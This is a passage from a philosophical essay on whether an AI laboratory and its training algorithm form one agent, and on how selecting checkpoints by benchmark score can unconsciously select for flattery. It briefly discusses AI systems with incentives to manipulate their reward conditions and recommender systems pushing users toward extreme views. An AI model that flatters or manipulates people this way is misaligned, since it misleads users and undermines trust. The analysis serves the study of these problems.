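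Suppose there are three possible actions, with rewards of 2, 5 and 3. Once the critic has learned these rewards, the actor chooses the second action. If the rewards change to 2, 1 and 3, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to the third action. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a simple system making one decision, a model with a single reward-maximising agent faithfully summarises the detailed model with two agents. This matters for safety because the system as a whole has an incentive to manipulate the situation that determines the reward, and a standard analysis of either component alone does not find it.

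Their definition of an agent is precise. Let c stand for the circumstances, including how everything else in the system behaves, and let π be a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions. A component is an agent with goal U if, in every c, it adopts a policy for which

E[U | π, c] ≥ E[U | π′, c] for every alternative policy π′,

where E[U | π, c] is the average value of U that the policy would bring about in those circumstances. This definition alone is far too generous. A stone counts as an agent if its goal is equally satisfied by every outcome. A *non-trivial* agent must therefore also change its policy between at least two sets of circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, components whose policies never change cannot add up to a non-trivial agent.

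The laboratory and its algorithm are a little like the actor and the critic. The algorithm raises the reward without access to what the laboratory ultimately wants, while the staff know what they want but don't set the weights. Together they produce models that neither could produce alone, and if the staff come to want something different, the models change. But neither the actor nor the critic has the goal that the whole system pursues, so describing the whole reveals something new. A laboratory's staff already have the goal of making a certain kind of model. If the composite of staff and algorithm pursues the same goal, calling it an agent adds little to saying that the laboratory uses an algorithm to get what it wants. The composite would be much more interesting if it reliably moved towards an outcome that was neither the staff's goal nor the training reward.

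Describing a system as one agent can also work better in some cases than in others. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, their error was 88.6% smaller when the median vote decided, but 9.3% larger when one randomly chosen citizen decided. Similarly, a composite might be a good candidate for an agent if the laboratory responds systematically to its results, and a poor one if it changes its settings haphazardly.

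Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* is mainly about when such groups can be culpable, but it also challenges the assumption that the people in a mixed group always form an agent by themselves. His example is a company's left-handed employees. They probably don't form a group agent that excludes their right-handed colleagues, because nothing coordinates them apart from the company as a whole, and they have no goals and do nothing as left-handers. It is hard to see how replacing all the right-handed employees with AI systems could turn the left-handed ones into a group agent, so the only agent present may be the mixed group.

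This is a good argument against saying that people must be the real agent wherever there are people, but it doesn't apply well to most AI laboratories. If every training computer failed for a month, the board could still meet, the staff could still argue about safety, and the company could decide to sue the supplier or switch to making software. Its people can coordinate without the algorithm, whereas its left-handed employees don't coordinate separately from the right-handed ones. The AI members that Storrs-Fox has in mind are also agents with goals that do the jobs of engineers and managers, and an update rule is a much weaker candidate for membership. His argument would apply better to a laboratory where software ran the whole research process and a few people, who never spoke to each other, filled the gaps.

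### Reasons to count it as a tool

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing *coupling* with *constitution*. Two things are coupled if each affects the other, but that doesn't make one part of the other. Adams and Aizawa joke that, on Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that philosophers have disputed the boundary between coupling and constitution since the first responses to the extended-mind thesis.

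Clark can reply that nobody credits the pencil with thoughts. A single brain cell doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it can be part of something that does. This is a fair reply to the joke, but the objection still holds against arguing that the algorithm is part of the agent just because the laboratory depends on it, or because each affects the other. A laboratory also depends on its cooling system, since the computers would overheat without it, and a hot day might make the staff postpone a training run, yet no one concludes that the cooling system helps the laboratory to think.

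A related worry is *cognitive bloat*. If everything that contributes to thinking is part of the thinker, then Google's servers are temporarily part of a scholar's mind when she looks something up online. The philosopher Robert Rupert used a phone book to make a similar point. He also argued that notebooks and memories are too different to belong to one scientific kind. For example, learning a new phone number can make an old one harder to remember, but writing down a new number doesn't affect the entries already in a notebook.

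*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that Rupert's point has less force against AI systems, which respond to their users and change as a result. Neural networks also show something like the interference that Rupert found lacking in notebooks, because training a network on new material can damage what it learned before. To avoid counting too much as part of the system, the article distinguishes *instrumental* contributions, like those of a calculator, from *constitutive* ones. A component is constitutive only if it is inseparably integrated into the system's computational architecture and indispensable to its information processing.

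This test is hard to apply without already knowing the answer. The algorithm is indispensable to the architecture of the composite, but it isn't part of the architecture of the laboratory, if the laboratory is a set of people and procedures that uses computers. Choosing which of these two systems to examine already settles whether the algorithm is part of the agent. "Inseparable" is also a high standard, since a laboratory can replace one reinforcement learning method with another in an afternoon and carry on with the same plans.

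*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes a test that is easier to use. An AI system can become part of its user's cognition if the two adapt to each other, if each causally influences the other, and if the system does the same job as the mental process it replaces. The mutual adaptation requirement excludes Google's servers, at least for a scholar who looks up one date, but it doesn't clearly exclude a training pipeline that the staff have spent a year adjusting.

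The philosopher Sven Nyholm instead describes people as supervising machines that have a limited kind of agency. His main example is a self-driving car, which steers, brakes and chooses a lane, but a person chose the destination, and people can stop the car or change how it works. Nyholm thinks that in such cases the machine acts under human authority, somewhat as a subordinate does. A training run fits this description well. The staff set the objective, watch the graphs and can stop the run at any moment, while the algorithm can't change the objective and has no authority over the staff.

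Nyholm's account explains why the relationship is so one-sided, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is a mere tool, because one part of an agent can control another part. A chief executive, for example, supervises her employees, and they are still part of the company. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* also defends mixed agents in which people keep control over the goals of the whole system.

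*Enactivists*, who think that cognition grows out of an organism's activity in its environment, set a more demanding standard. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, uses three conditions from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must set its own boundaries as a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms, which come from what it needs to continue existing. A person with Parkinson's disease is not the agent of her tremors because, although they start inside her body, they don't serve anything she values.

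An update rule fails these conditions. It does nothing to keep itself running and can't seek more electricity if the supply runs out. The loss matters to the people who chose it, but lowering it does the algorithm no good. Tomczyk still allows that equipment can be more than a tool. She argues that a person and an artefact can together meet all three conditions, because the living person supplies the motive and the processes that achieve the goal are spread across both. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's staff could supply what the algorithm lacks, and the two together could meet the conditions.

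Her argument relies on giving observers some freedom over where to draw the boundary. She borrows an example from Fred Cummins, in which a cat moves her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm. The kitten alone is not an agent here, because its mother moves it, but the cat family as one system is the source of its own movement and meets the conditions. If observers may redraw boundaries like this, self-maintenance rules out only the algorithm by itself as an agent and doesn't settle whether the agent is the laboratory or the composite.

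*Extended human agency* (Noller, 2024) argues that AI extends human agency, and treats it as neither just a tool nor a separate agent. Noller notes that neural networks learn from data, such as published texts, that already carry human purposes, and that people then use the results for further purposes. This makes the algorithm more important than a hammer, but the purposes remain human, so Noller is closer to the tool view than his criticism of it suggests.

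### From a thermostat to a change of goal

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below 20°C. If its owner checked the temperature and worked the heater herself, that would be something she did, so the parity principle seems to make the thermostat part of her. The thermostat also meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions more easily than a language model does, since it is always available and hardly anyone checks whether it is working properly. This looks like a case of bloat, since the thermostat is a tool and a theory that makes it anything more is probably wrong. It fails the test of mutual adaptation because it doesn't adapt to its owner beyond following the dial setting. It also fails to be a non-trivial agent. If an electrician wired the heater wrongly, so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. The owner would notice and call the electrician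 back, so she and the thermostat together respond to the change, but only because she does.

A breeder who wants more milk keeps the daughters of her best cows, year after year. Unlike a thermostat, the cows are alive, maintain themselves and pursue goals, so they meet the enactivist conditions that an update rule fails. That doesn't make them parts of the breeder, because high milk yields are not among their goals. Heredity, which turns her choices into changes in the herd, has no goals at all. Anyone who knew what the breeder wanted and how heredity works could predict that the herd would give more milk, and that she would start breeding for beef if its price rose, without treating her and the herd as a larger agent. Someone could still draw a boundary around them, as Cummins does around the cat family, and describe a single system that seeks milk or beef. But a person and a process can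 be powerful together without forming a further agent, even when the process produces most of the change and its results surprise the person.

The third case is a laboratory whose staff go home while a run continues. At Olmo 3's average rate, the algorithm would make more than 6,000 updates in ten hours. On Nyholm's account, their absence changes little, since supervisors don't have to watch all the time so long as they can intervene when it matters. The updates still follow from settings that people chose. But if the loss rises sharply overnight and a program merely records this in a log, it seems wrong to say that the laboratory knows the run is failing, because no one has read the log. *The Library Theorem* (2026) argues similarly that external files extend an AI model's reasoning only when the model consults them.

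If the program stops the run and restores a checkpoint, the laboratory has acted on the information, and the hybrid account describes the night better than the tool view does. A defender of the tool view has to say that the laboratory made its decision weeks earlier, when the staff installed the program. That is plausible for a simple threshold, but less plausible when the program combines several measurements and selects among several responses, because the staff then decided only how the decision would be made. Such a program does a job that a night-shift engineer would otherwise do as part of the laboratory's decision-making, and there is little reason to treat it differently from the electricity company's account records. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the algorithm that computes the updates, because it carries out the run but doesn't determine whether the run should continue.

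In the last case, a result changes what the staff want. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to give the shortest correct answer it can. The run succeeds, but testers find that the model now gives instant, useless answers to vague questions. The staff decide that they want a model that finds out what the user needs, and that they never really wanted short answers. They write a new reward that gives credit for asking a good question. The staff shaped the model through the algorithm and then changed their own goal because of the result, so the case meets the standard of mutual adaptation that the thermostat failed. The breeder might also change her goal if she noticed that her best milkers were going lame.

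But results change people's goals in every science. An astronomer who sees something unexpected may abandon her project and start another, and that doesn't make her telescope part of her. The staff would probably have changed their goal in the same way if they had read about the same result in a competitor's paper. If so, their own run gave them information, and they chose the new goal themselves. The algorithm played no part in their debate about what the new goal should be, and it would have kept optimizing the old reward indefinitely.

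The answer could be different for a laboratory that revises its goals over hundreds of runs, where each run depends on the previous revision and shapes the next one. No single paper could replace that history. Predicting what such a laboratory will want next year might require knowing its people, its procedures and also which behaviours its algorithm produces easily, because the staff will see those behaviours most often and may come to plan around them. The algorithm still couldn't decide anything, but predictions about the laboratory would be worse if they treated the algorithm as a neutral instrument than if they were based on a description of the two together.

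## Where would the boundary of such an agent lie?

If a laboratory and its training algorithm form a single agent, that agent might contain much more than engineers and gradient updates. Paid raters compare the model's answers, users press a thumbs-up button, another company owns the computers, and an earlier model may have written some of the training data. All of them affect the finished model. But according to the coupling objection, that influence can't be enough to make them parts of the agent, because it would also make the power station a part.

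### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

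Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

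against 0.30 if it chooses left. Suppose someone now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

The test also involves making the choice have no effect. If the mouse landed on a random square whatever it chose, it would have no reason to change its choice when the cheese moved. A system that changed its behaviour anyway would be reacting to the cheese for some other reason. A similar test shows what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so the ice matters to it only because of the cheese.

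The test is fair only if the system can find out about the change, for example through repeated trials, and has time to adjust.

### From an update rule to a whole laboratory

The update rule alone fails the test in the same way as the thermostat with the wrongly wired heater. If a bug makes the software add each correction to the weights instead of subtracting it, the loss climbs, and the rule keeps computing corrections from the same formula until somebody stops the run.

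In reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the whole training process as an agent, including the learning rule, the model and the reward. Its actions are the model's answers. If raters start to prefer short answers, and developers keep updating the reward from their ratings, the model's answers will get shorter over the next hours or days of training. But the process responds only to changes that affect the reward. If flattery starts to drive customers away while the raters still like it, training will keep producing flattery.

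A frozen model, whose weights no longer change, generally isn't an agent by this test, because it doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. This conclusion fits a game-playing program better than a current chatbot. Kenton and colleagues point out that we can easily tell a person that the consequences of her actions have changed. We can now tell a language model too. If we write in its instructions that the "delete" command now copies files, it may stop using that command to clear space. It is debatable whether the model has adapted, since its weights are the same and only the text it receives is different.

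The laboratory without its training runs consists of people, procedures and a budget, and its actions include choosing rewards and releasing models. If a model's flattery drives customers away, the staff may notice within weeks and choose a new reward. If a regulator dictated every detail of the model, the choice of reward would have no effect, and the staff would have no reason to revise it. The laboratory therefore passes both parts of the test.

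The composite also passes, and its actions include the model's answers. The algorithm alone can adapt it to the raters' new taste within days. Adapting to the loss of customers might take months, because the staff have to notice the problem, change the reward and train the model again.

The test is unreliable at telling one agent from two agents with the same goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a person and a robot that share a goal, where the robot has to work out what the person wants by watching her. The test assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they consider a mistake and hope to fix. It could make the same mistake with a laboratory and a training process that pursue the same goal, so if it identified them as one agent, that would be weak evidence that they are.

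The results also depend on how much time the test allows and whether it covers the process that created the system. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, because designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a frozen model together with its developers adapts when they release the next version. The agent could include more if the test lasts longer. Within an hour, perhaps only a training process that is already running can adapt. Within a few months the laboratory can, and over several years its investors might replace the management.

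### Who is inside?

The causal test suggests a rough way to sort the contested cases. Something is part of the agent if it changes what it does when the agent's goal requires a change. If it changes only for other reasons, or not at all, it is outside the agent, and the agent has to adjust to it.

A stricter rule of thumb in reinforcement learning is that whatever the agent can't change at will belongs to its environment, even if the agent knows everything about it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) states this rule for software that learns to move objects. The rule is too strict for an organisation, because a laboratory can't change its chief scientist's mind at will, and the rule would therefore count that mind as part of the laboratory's environment.

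**Paid raters** are partly inside the boundary. If the laboratory tells them to penalise flattery, their ratings may change the next day, much as an employee's work would. Having little power over the laboratory's goals doesn't exclude them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that ordinary companies rely on lower-level employees with too little authority to redirect the company to their own ends. Pettit's requirement that members knowingly go along with the group is a bigger obstacle, because a rater who works through a contractor may not know whose model she is rating. Raters also have tastes that the instructions don't cover. If they tend to prefer long answers, the laboratory has to correct for that, as it would for a biased instrument. It makes sense to treat the judgements they make under instruction as the laboratory's own, and their other tastes as part of its environment.

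**Users** are outside the agent, even when their thumbs-up becomes part of the reward, because they press the button for their own reasons and the laboratory can't instruct them. Keeping them outside also matters for safety, as an example from Kenton and colleagues shows. A system that recommends content may gain by pushing people towards extreme views, because their clicks then become easier to predict. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not help. If developers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore what the system recommends. The system would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. If we counted users as parts of the agent, this manipulation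 of other people would look like an agent adjusting itself.

**Earlier models that write training data** are inside the boundary if the laboratory controls them, meaning it can give them new instructions or replace them when their output stops being useful. A competitor's model is outside, because the laboratory can choose whether to use its answers but can't retrain it. In either case, the new model may pick up habits that nobody chose from the model that wrote its data, and those habits may remain after the older model is deleted. A company can similarly keep using a staff handbook after the employee who wrote it has left.

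Cloud suppliers are normally outside the boundary. A laboratory could move a run to another company's computers without changing its goals or how it responds to results. The laboratory and its supplier are also separate legal agents because, as *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* explains, a corporation owns property, makes contracts and sues in its own name. But legal boundaries don't always match how a model is made. If a laboratory hired its contractor's raters directly, they would move inside its legal boundary, but their ratings could stay the same.

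Investors can be inside or outside the agent, depending on what they are doing. Shareholders take part in the company's decision structure when they elect directors, but if they threaten to sell their shares, they put market pressure on the company, which has to respond to them as it does to customers.

Outside evaluators are the hardest case, because they may know more about the laboratory than many of its employees. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They also affected the report, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match the updated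 review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

Some evaluators go further and place their own staff inside a laboratory. If their findings would change when the laboratory needed a favourable report, they have become part of the laboratory, whoever pays their salaries. Otherwise they are outside the agent, even if they have desks in its building, and the laboratory has to adapt to what they find. This is harder to judge when passages can be removed from their reports, because readers can't see whether the missing text mattered. The *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

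### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system is an agent only relative to a *reference frame*, which consists of four choices:

- *What is inside the system?* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which might or might not count as part of her, depending on what she is doing.
- *What counts as the source of an action?* A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. In harder cases, the answer depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
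- *Which goals are meaningful?* Any behaviour at all is consistent with being indifferent to every outcome, and one could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.
- *Which changes count as adapting?* A rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any variation in output counts, and fixed if only a change in the rule counts.

The last choice explains the uncertainty about the frozen chatbot. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method's results depend on which variables the observer chooses. If an observer models a company using customer numbers but not profit, the method may identify customer numbers as the company's goal.

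Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which suggests that the question of whether the composite is an agent might be empty, because anyone could get the answer they wanted by choosing a suitable frame. One reply is that speed also depends on the frame. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both statements are true. But physicists have exact rules for converting between frames. Abel and colleagues don't define a frame for agency mathematically, and they leave open how to choose one.

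Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows on a small scale how to deal with a movable boundary. A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the screen image before processing it, and we can count the shrinking as part of the program or part of the game. The program behaves identically either way, but standard theory can give different guarantees about how well it will do. In Jiang's simplest example, two equally likely situations give rewards of 1 and 0, the program can't tell them apart, and only one action is possible, so the average reward is 0.5. The theory guarantees 0.5 if the step that makes the situations indistinguishable counts as part of the environment, but only −0.5 if it counts as part of the program. Jiang therefore rebuilds the analysis from quantities that stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn.

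Some claims about a laboratory don't depend on where the boundary lies. For example, researchers can measure whether a model flatters people more after training on their thumbs-up ratings. But whether the agent manipulated someone else or adjusted a part of itself depends on whether the boundary includes those people.

Some frames make better predictions than others, and this is the best reply to the charge of emptiness. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that treating something as an agent indifferent to every outcome makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantial ones. In their simulation of voting countries, treating each country as one agent made predictions worse when a random citizen decided. A grouping can therefore fail even if the observer wants it to be right.

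A sceptic can answer that the best boundary depends on what we want to predict. The laboratory alone may be the better unit for predicting whether a launch will be delayed, while the laboratory and its training runs together may be better for predicting how the next model will behave. This is a good reason to stop looking for a single correct boundary, but we can still be wrong about which boundary is best for a given prediction.

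*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues against even this much dependence on observers. It locates agency in a system's own initiation of action, and objects that interpretations can vary with how much agency the observer assumes. Abel and colleagues would reply that the source of an action is also relative to a frame. The 2026 paper treats how an action starts and how a system determines its boundary as separate problems, so its account wouldn't settle whether a training run starts with the engineer who types the command, the manager who asked for it, or a larger system that includes both.

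The question also becomes more tractable if the answer doesn't have to be yes or no. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva ranks low overall. It can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. By this account, a training process might score highly on learning and poorly on planning, while a laboratory can do both.

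### Agency as something people ascribe

Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people ascribe to one another, and sometimes to machines, rather than a property of a model. How people ascribe it varies with the observer and the social setting. They use an account of agency with two dimensions. *Flexibility* means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. *Accountability* means that others can praise or blame one's behaviour, and that one can have rights and duties to act. All six definitions of agents they examined from 1990s AI research included some flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any accountability.

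On this view, the boundary of an agent depends partly on whom people expect to answer for what happens, so we can't find it by examining the system alone. Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving a car, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. Flexibility and accountability are distributed differently in each case, which is why people argue about who should answer for accidents. They also warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by presenting their products as agents. A company therefore has an interest in drawing the boundary around the model and excluding itself.

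The main objection is that a system can pursue a goal whether or not anyone holds it accountable. A mouse looks for cheese when nobody is watching, and a program can break into a computer before anyone has decided whom to blame. Timaite and Castelle could reply that these cases show flexibility, which is only one dimension of agency. The disagreement is then partly about what "agency" means. Predicting what a system will do requires knowing about its flexibility, and the causal test can be used for this without settling who is accountable.

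The two approaches nevertheless agree about frozen models. Timaite and Castelle observe that a user would achieve little by blaming an AI agent for a failure, because current models don't learn continually. A frozen model also generally fails the causal test, because it doesn't adapt when its actions start to attract blame. The laboratory can adapt by retraining the model or withdrawing it.

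## What are developers selecting when they keep one run and discard the rest?

A laboratory changes its models partly by choosing among them. It trains several candidates, compares them on a few measures and keeps one, which also has many traits that nobody compared. Animal breeders have done the same for centuries, and Darwin began his case for evolution in *The Origin of Species* (1859) by describing their work. He distinguished two ways people change a breed by selection.

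In *methodical selection*, a breeder chooses which animals to breed in order to change a particular trait. Sir John Sebright, who bred pigeons, said he could produce any feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In Saxony, professional judges of merino sheep put each animal on a table and studied it three times, months apart, before picking the best for breeding.

In *unconscious selection*, people keep the animals they like best. A man who owns pointers wants good dogs, so he breeds from his best ones, with no wish to alter the breed. If enough owners do this for long enough, the breed changes anyway. Darwin thought that King Charles's spaniel had changed a great deal in this way since that king's time. He added that nobody could notice such slow changes without old measurements or careful drawings to compare against.

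Darwin's clearest case of unconscious selection is two flocks of Leicester sheep. Their owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had both bred purely from Mr Bakewell's stock for more than fifty years, and nobody suspected either of bringing in other blood. Yet the two flocks had come to look like different varieties, which neither man could have expected or wanted.

"Unconscious" here describes how a choice relates to one particular trait. Even a breeder who examines every sheep closely, as Buckley may have, can make a single choice that is methodical for the weight of the fleece but unconscious for the shape of the head.

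### From sheep to checkpoints

If a team has two checkpoints with similar scores and keeps the one that flatters users less because it wants a less flattering model, it is selecting methodically against flattery. If it instead keeps the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score, and high-scoring checkpoints tend to flatter more, it is selecting methodically for the score and unconsciously for flattery.

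Real practices fall at different points between these two cases. The alignment tests that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra are near the methodical end, since they test for particular dispositions and can stop a release. Darwin's seed-raisers worked similarly once a variety was well established. They went over the beds and pulled up the "rogues" that fell short of the standard, rather than picking out the best plants. Roguing removes known faults but leaves any that the standard doesn't cover.

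When developers choose a run by its benchmark results, as the developers of Tulu 3 did, they select methodically for the skills the tests cover, but their selection for tone, caution or honesty is unconscious unless a test happens to measure those traits.

OpenAI's "vibe checks", which rely on staff impressions, are the closest to the man with the pointers. They have an advantage over benchmarks because a tester may notice a trait that no benchmark covers. Once she names it and her colleagues start looking for it, they can select against it methodically.

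If two laboratories start from the same open base model, and each keeps whichever candidate its own staff like best, their models may differ noticeably in character after several rounds, as the flocks did. The difference could come from the staffs' different tastes or from chance, which can also make two small flocks diverge.

Darwin described two limits on breeders. They can hardly select for anything they can't see from outside, which he thought explained why domestic breeds differ so much in appearance and so little in their internal organs. Similarly, developers who test only single answers won't see a disposition that appears only in long conversations. Breeders also have to wait for a variation to appear. Darwin wrote that nobody would try to make a fantail until he saw a pigeon with a slightly unusual tail. Developers have more freedom because they can write a reward for behaviour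 that their model rarely shows, but the model must still show it occasionally for the reward to have any effect.

### A toy that sorts balls by size

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses a toy to separate two ideas that people tend to blur when they use the word "selection". The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. It also has several disks with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. If you collect all the balls at the top and shake the toy, the green ones fall to the bottom and the red ones stay at the top.

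Only the green balls get through, and they get through because they are small. So there is *selection of* green balls, but *selection for* small size. If there had been a small red ball, it would have fallen through too.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait in living things. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that individuals with the trait do better on average than those without it.

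We can adapt both definitions to training. There is selection of a property if developers keep runs with that property more often than runs without it. There is selection for the property if it causes developers to keep the runs that have it.

Suppose a team keeps the run with the best score on an automatically marked mathematics test. Flattering runs score higher, but only because longer reinforcement learning made them both more accurate and more flattering. This is selection of flattery but not selection for it. Now suppose the score comes from users, who vote for the answer they prefer and enjoy compliments. Flattery itself now raises the score, so there is selection for flattery even if everybody at the company dislikes it.

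Darwin's distinction is about what people meant to change, and Sober's is about what caused them to keep one candidate over another, so flattery in the voting example is both unconscious and selected for. Whether flattery was selected for affects how the team can fix it. In the mathematics example, the team might find a way to train for longer without making the model more flattering. In the voting example, collecting more votes won't help, because the team will then pick the more flattering candidate more reliably.

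The team could tell the two situations apart by editing the compliments out of each run's answers, leaving everything else alone, and scoring the answers again. If the ranking stays the same, the compliments weren't affecting it. Sober suggests the same approach for finding out whether hearts evolved because they pump blood or because they make thumping noises. A biologist could muffle the noise in some animals, stop the pumping in others, and see which group suffers.

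### Can anything without a mind select for one trait?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (2007), in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, argued that biologists aren't entitled to talk about selection for a trait in nature. A polar bear's whiteness and its match with its surroundings, for example, always occur together, so the same bears lived and died whichever trait we say was selected for. Fodor thought that selecting for one of the two would require sensitivity to cases that never arose, such as a white bear in an orange landscape, which a person can consider but natural selection can't.

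Breeding is different on this view. "Because breeders have minds, there's a fact of the matter" about which traits they breed for, and anyone can ask them.

Fodor later developed the argument in a book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Sober sets it out roughly as follows:

1. If there is selection for one trait but not for another that always accompanies it, then certain claims must be true about what would have happened if the two had come apart.
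2. Those claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection-for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection-for.
5. So there is never selection for one of the two traits but not the other.

Sober accepts the first and third steps. He cites R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios against the fourth. In a population that mates at random, where sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters. This general claim covers cases that never arose, and it doesn't refer to minds. Sober also doubts that we need a law to say what caused what. If someone slipped on a banana skin and fell, the slip caused the fall even if there are no laws about banana skins.

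In a letter about the original essay, the biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined that all the white bears happened to be born on Thursdays. Nobody would conclude that the bears had been selected for being born on a Thursday, since birthdays don't help a bear catch seals. Fodor answered that he was asking what in the process of selection distinguishes the two traits, not how scientists can tell them apart.

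The toy seems to be a counterexample to his argument, because it has no mind and still sorts by size rather than colour. It does so because a ball's size affects whether it fits through a hole. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the small pieces and a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees that the user's purpose settles whether we call it selection for being small or for being large, but it is still selection for size, whatever the user thinks about colour.

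Another objection, from Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's 2010 letter to the London Review of Books, is that if "selected for" simply means "causes reproductive success", biologists can't also use reproductive success to explain why a trait was selected for. But it is still a substantial discovery that camouflage, and not birthdays, helped the bears survive. Sober has the stronger argument, and a causal notion of selection-for applies to both mindless processes and laboratories.

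Developers can still face Fodor's problem even though they have minds, because they usually see their candidates through metrics. Suppose that in a batch of twenty runs, the more accurate a run is, the more confident it sounds. The team sincerely says that it is selecting for accuracy. If it had wanted a confident tone instead, it would have seen the same ranking and kept the same run. The team's intention settles what it was trying to do, but it didn't affect which model the team kept.

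Developers' intentions make a difference only if they act on them. To avoid selecting for confidence, for example, they could write questions for which the right answer is hesitant and a confident answer is wrong, then compare the runs again. Natural selection can't design such a test, so this is a real advantage developers have over it, but they can test only for distinctions they have thought of. If none of them has thought of flattery, their model may flatter people even though they never meant to select for it.

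Asking people what they are selecting for works better with one breeder than with a committee. Three reviewers might back the same run, one because it is accurate, another because it is friendly and a third because it is cheap to operate. On French's account, the company's official reason is the one in its policy, but the run might have won enough votes for a different reason.

### How far does an unmeasured trait move?

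When people select on a trait they measure, linked traits they don't measure tend to change too, which is called a *correlated shift*. Darwin called the links between traits "correlation of growth" and knew little about their causes, but the expected size of the shift follows from simple statistics.

Suppose a team trains twenty runs with different settings and random seeds. The runs' benchmark scores and levels of flattery each follow a bell curve, with a moderate correlation of 0.4 between them. We can measure both traits in standard deviations, which describe how widely the runs spread around their average.

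The best of twenty scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.4, a run's expected flattery is 0.4 times its score, so the expected shift is

0.4 × 1.87 ≈ 0.75 standard deviations.

A run at that level flatters more than about 77% of runs from the same batch do. That level is an average, though, and there is roughly a one in five chance that the winner flatters less than a typical run, so a single round of selection could easily do no harm.

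Repeating the selection makes the shift much larger and more reliable. If the team uses each winner as the starting point for twenty new runs, and the new runs vary as much as the old ones did, five rounds increase flattery by about 3.7 standard deviations. Only about one in 10,000 of the original runs would have been that flattering. No single round would look alarming, because each winner is only somewhat more flattering than its rivals. Laboratories have an advantage over Darwin's spaniel owners because they can keep the old models and test them again.

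Measuring flattery would solve most of the problem in this example. If the team ranked the runs by score minus 0.4 times flattery, the expected shift in flattery would be zero, and the expected gain in score would fall only from 1.87 to 1.71 standard deviations. Once somebody measures a trait accurately, developers can avoid unconsciously selecting for it with little loss in score, but models have far more traits than developers have tests for.

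The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption for this example. A real correlation could be close to zero or negative, and if it were negative, choosing the highest scorer would make the model less flattering.

### What one run inherits from another

The figure of 3.7 also assumes that each round inherits everything from the previous winner. Breeders use a simple equation to allow for incomplete inheritance:

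R = h² × S

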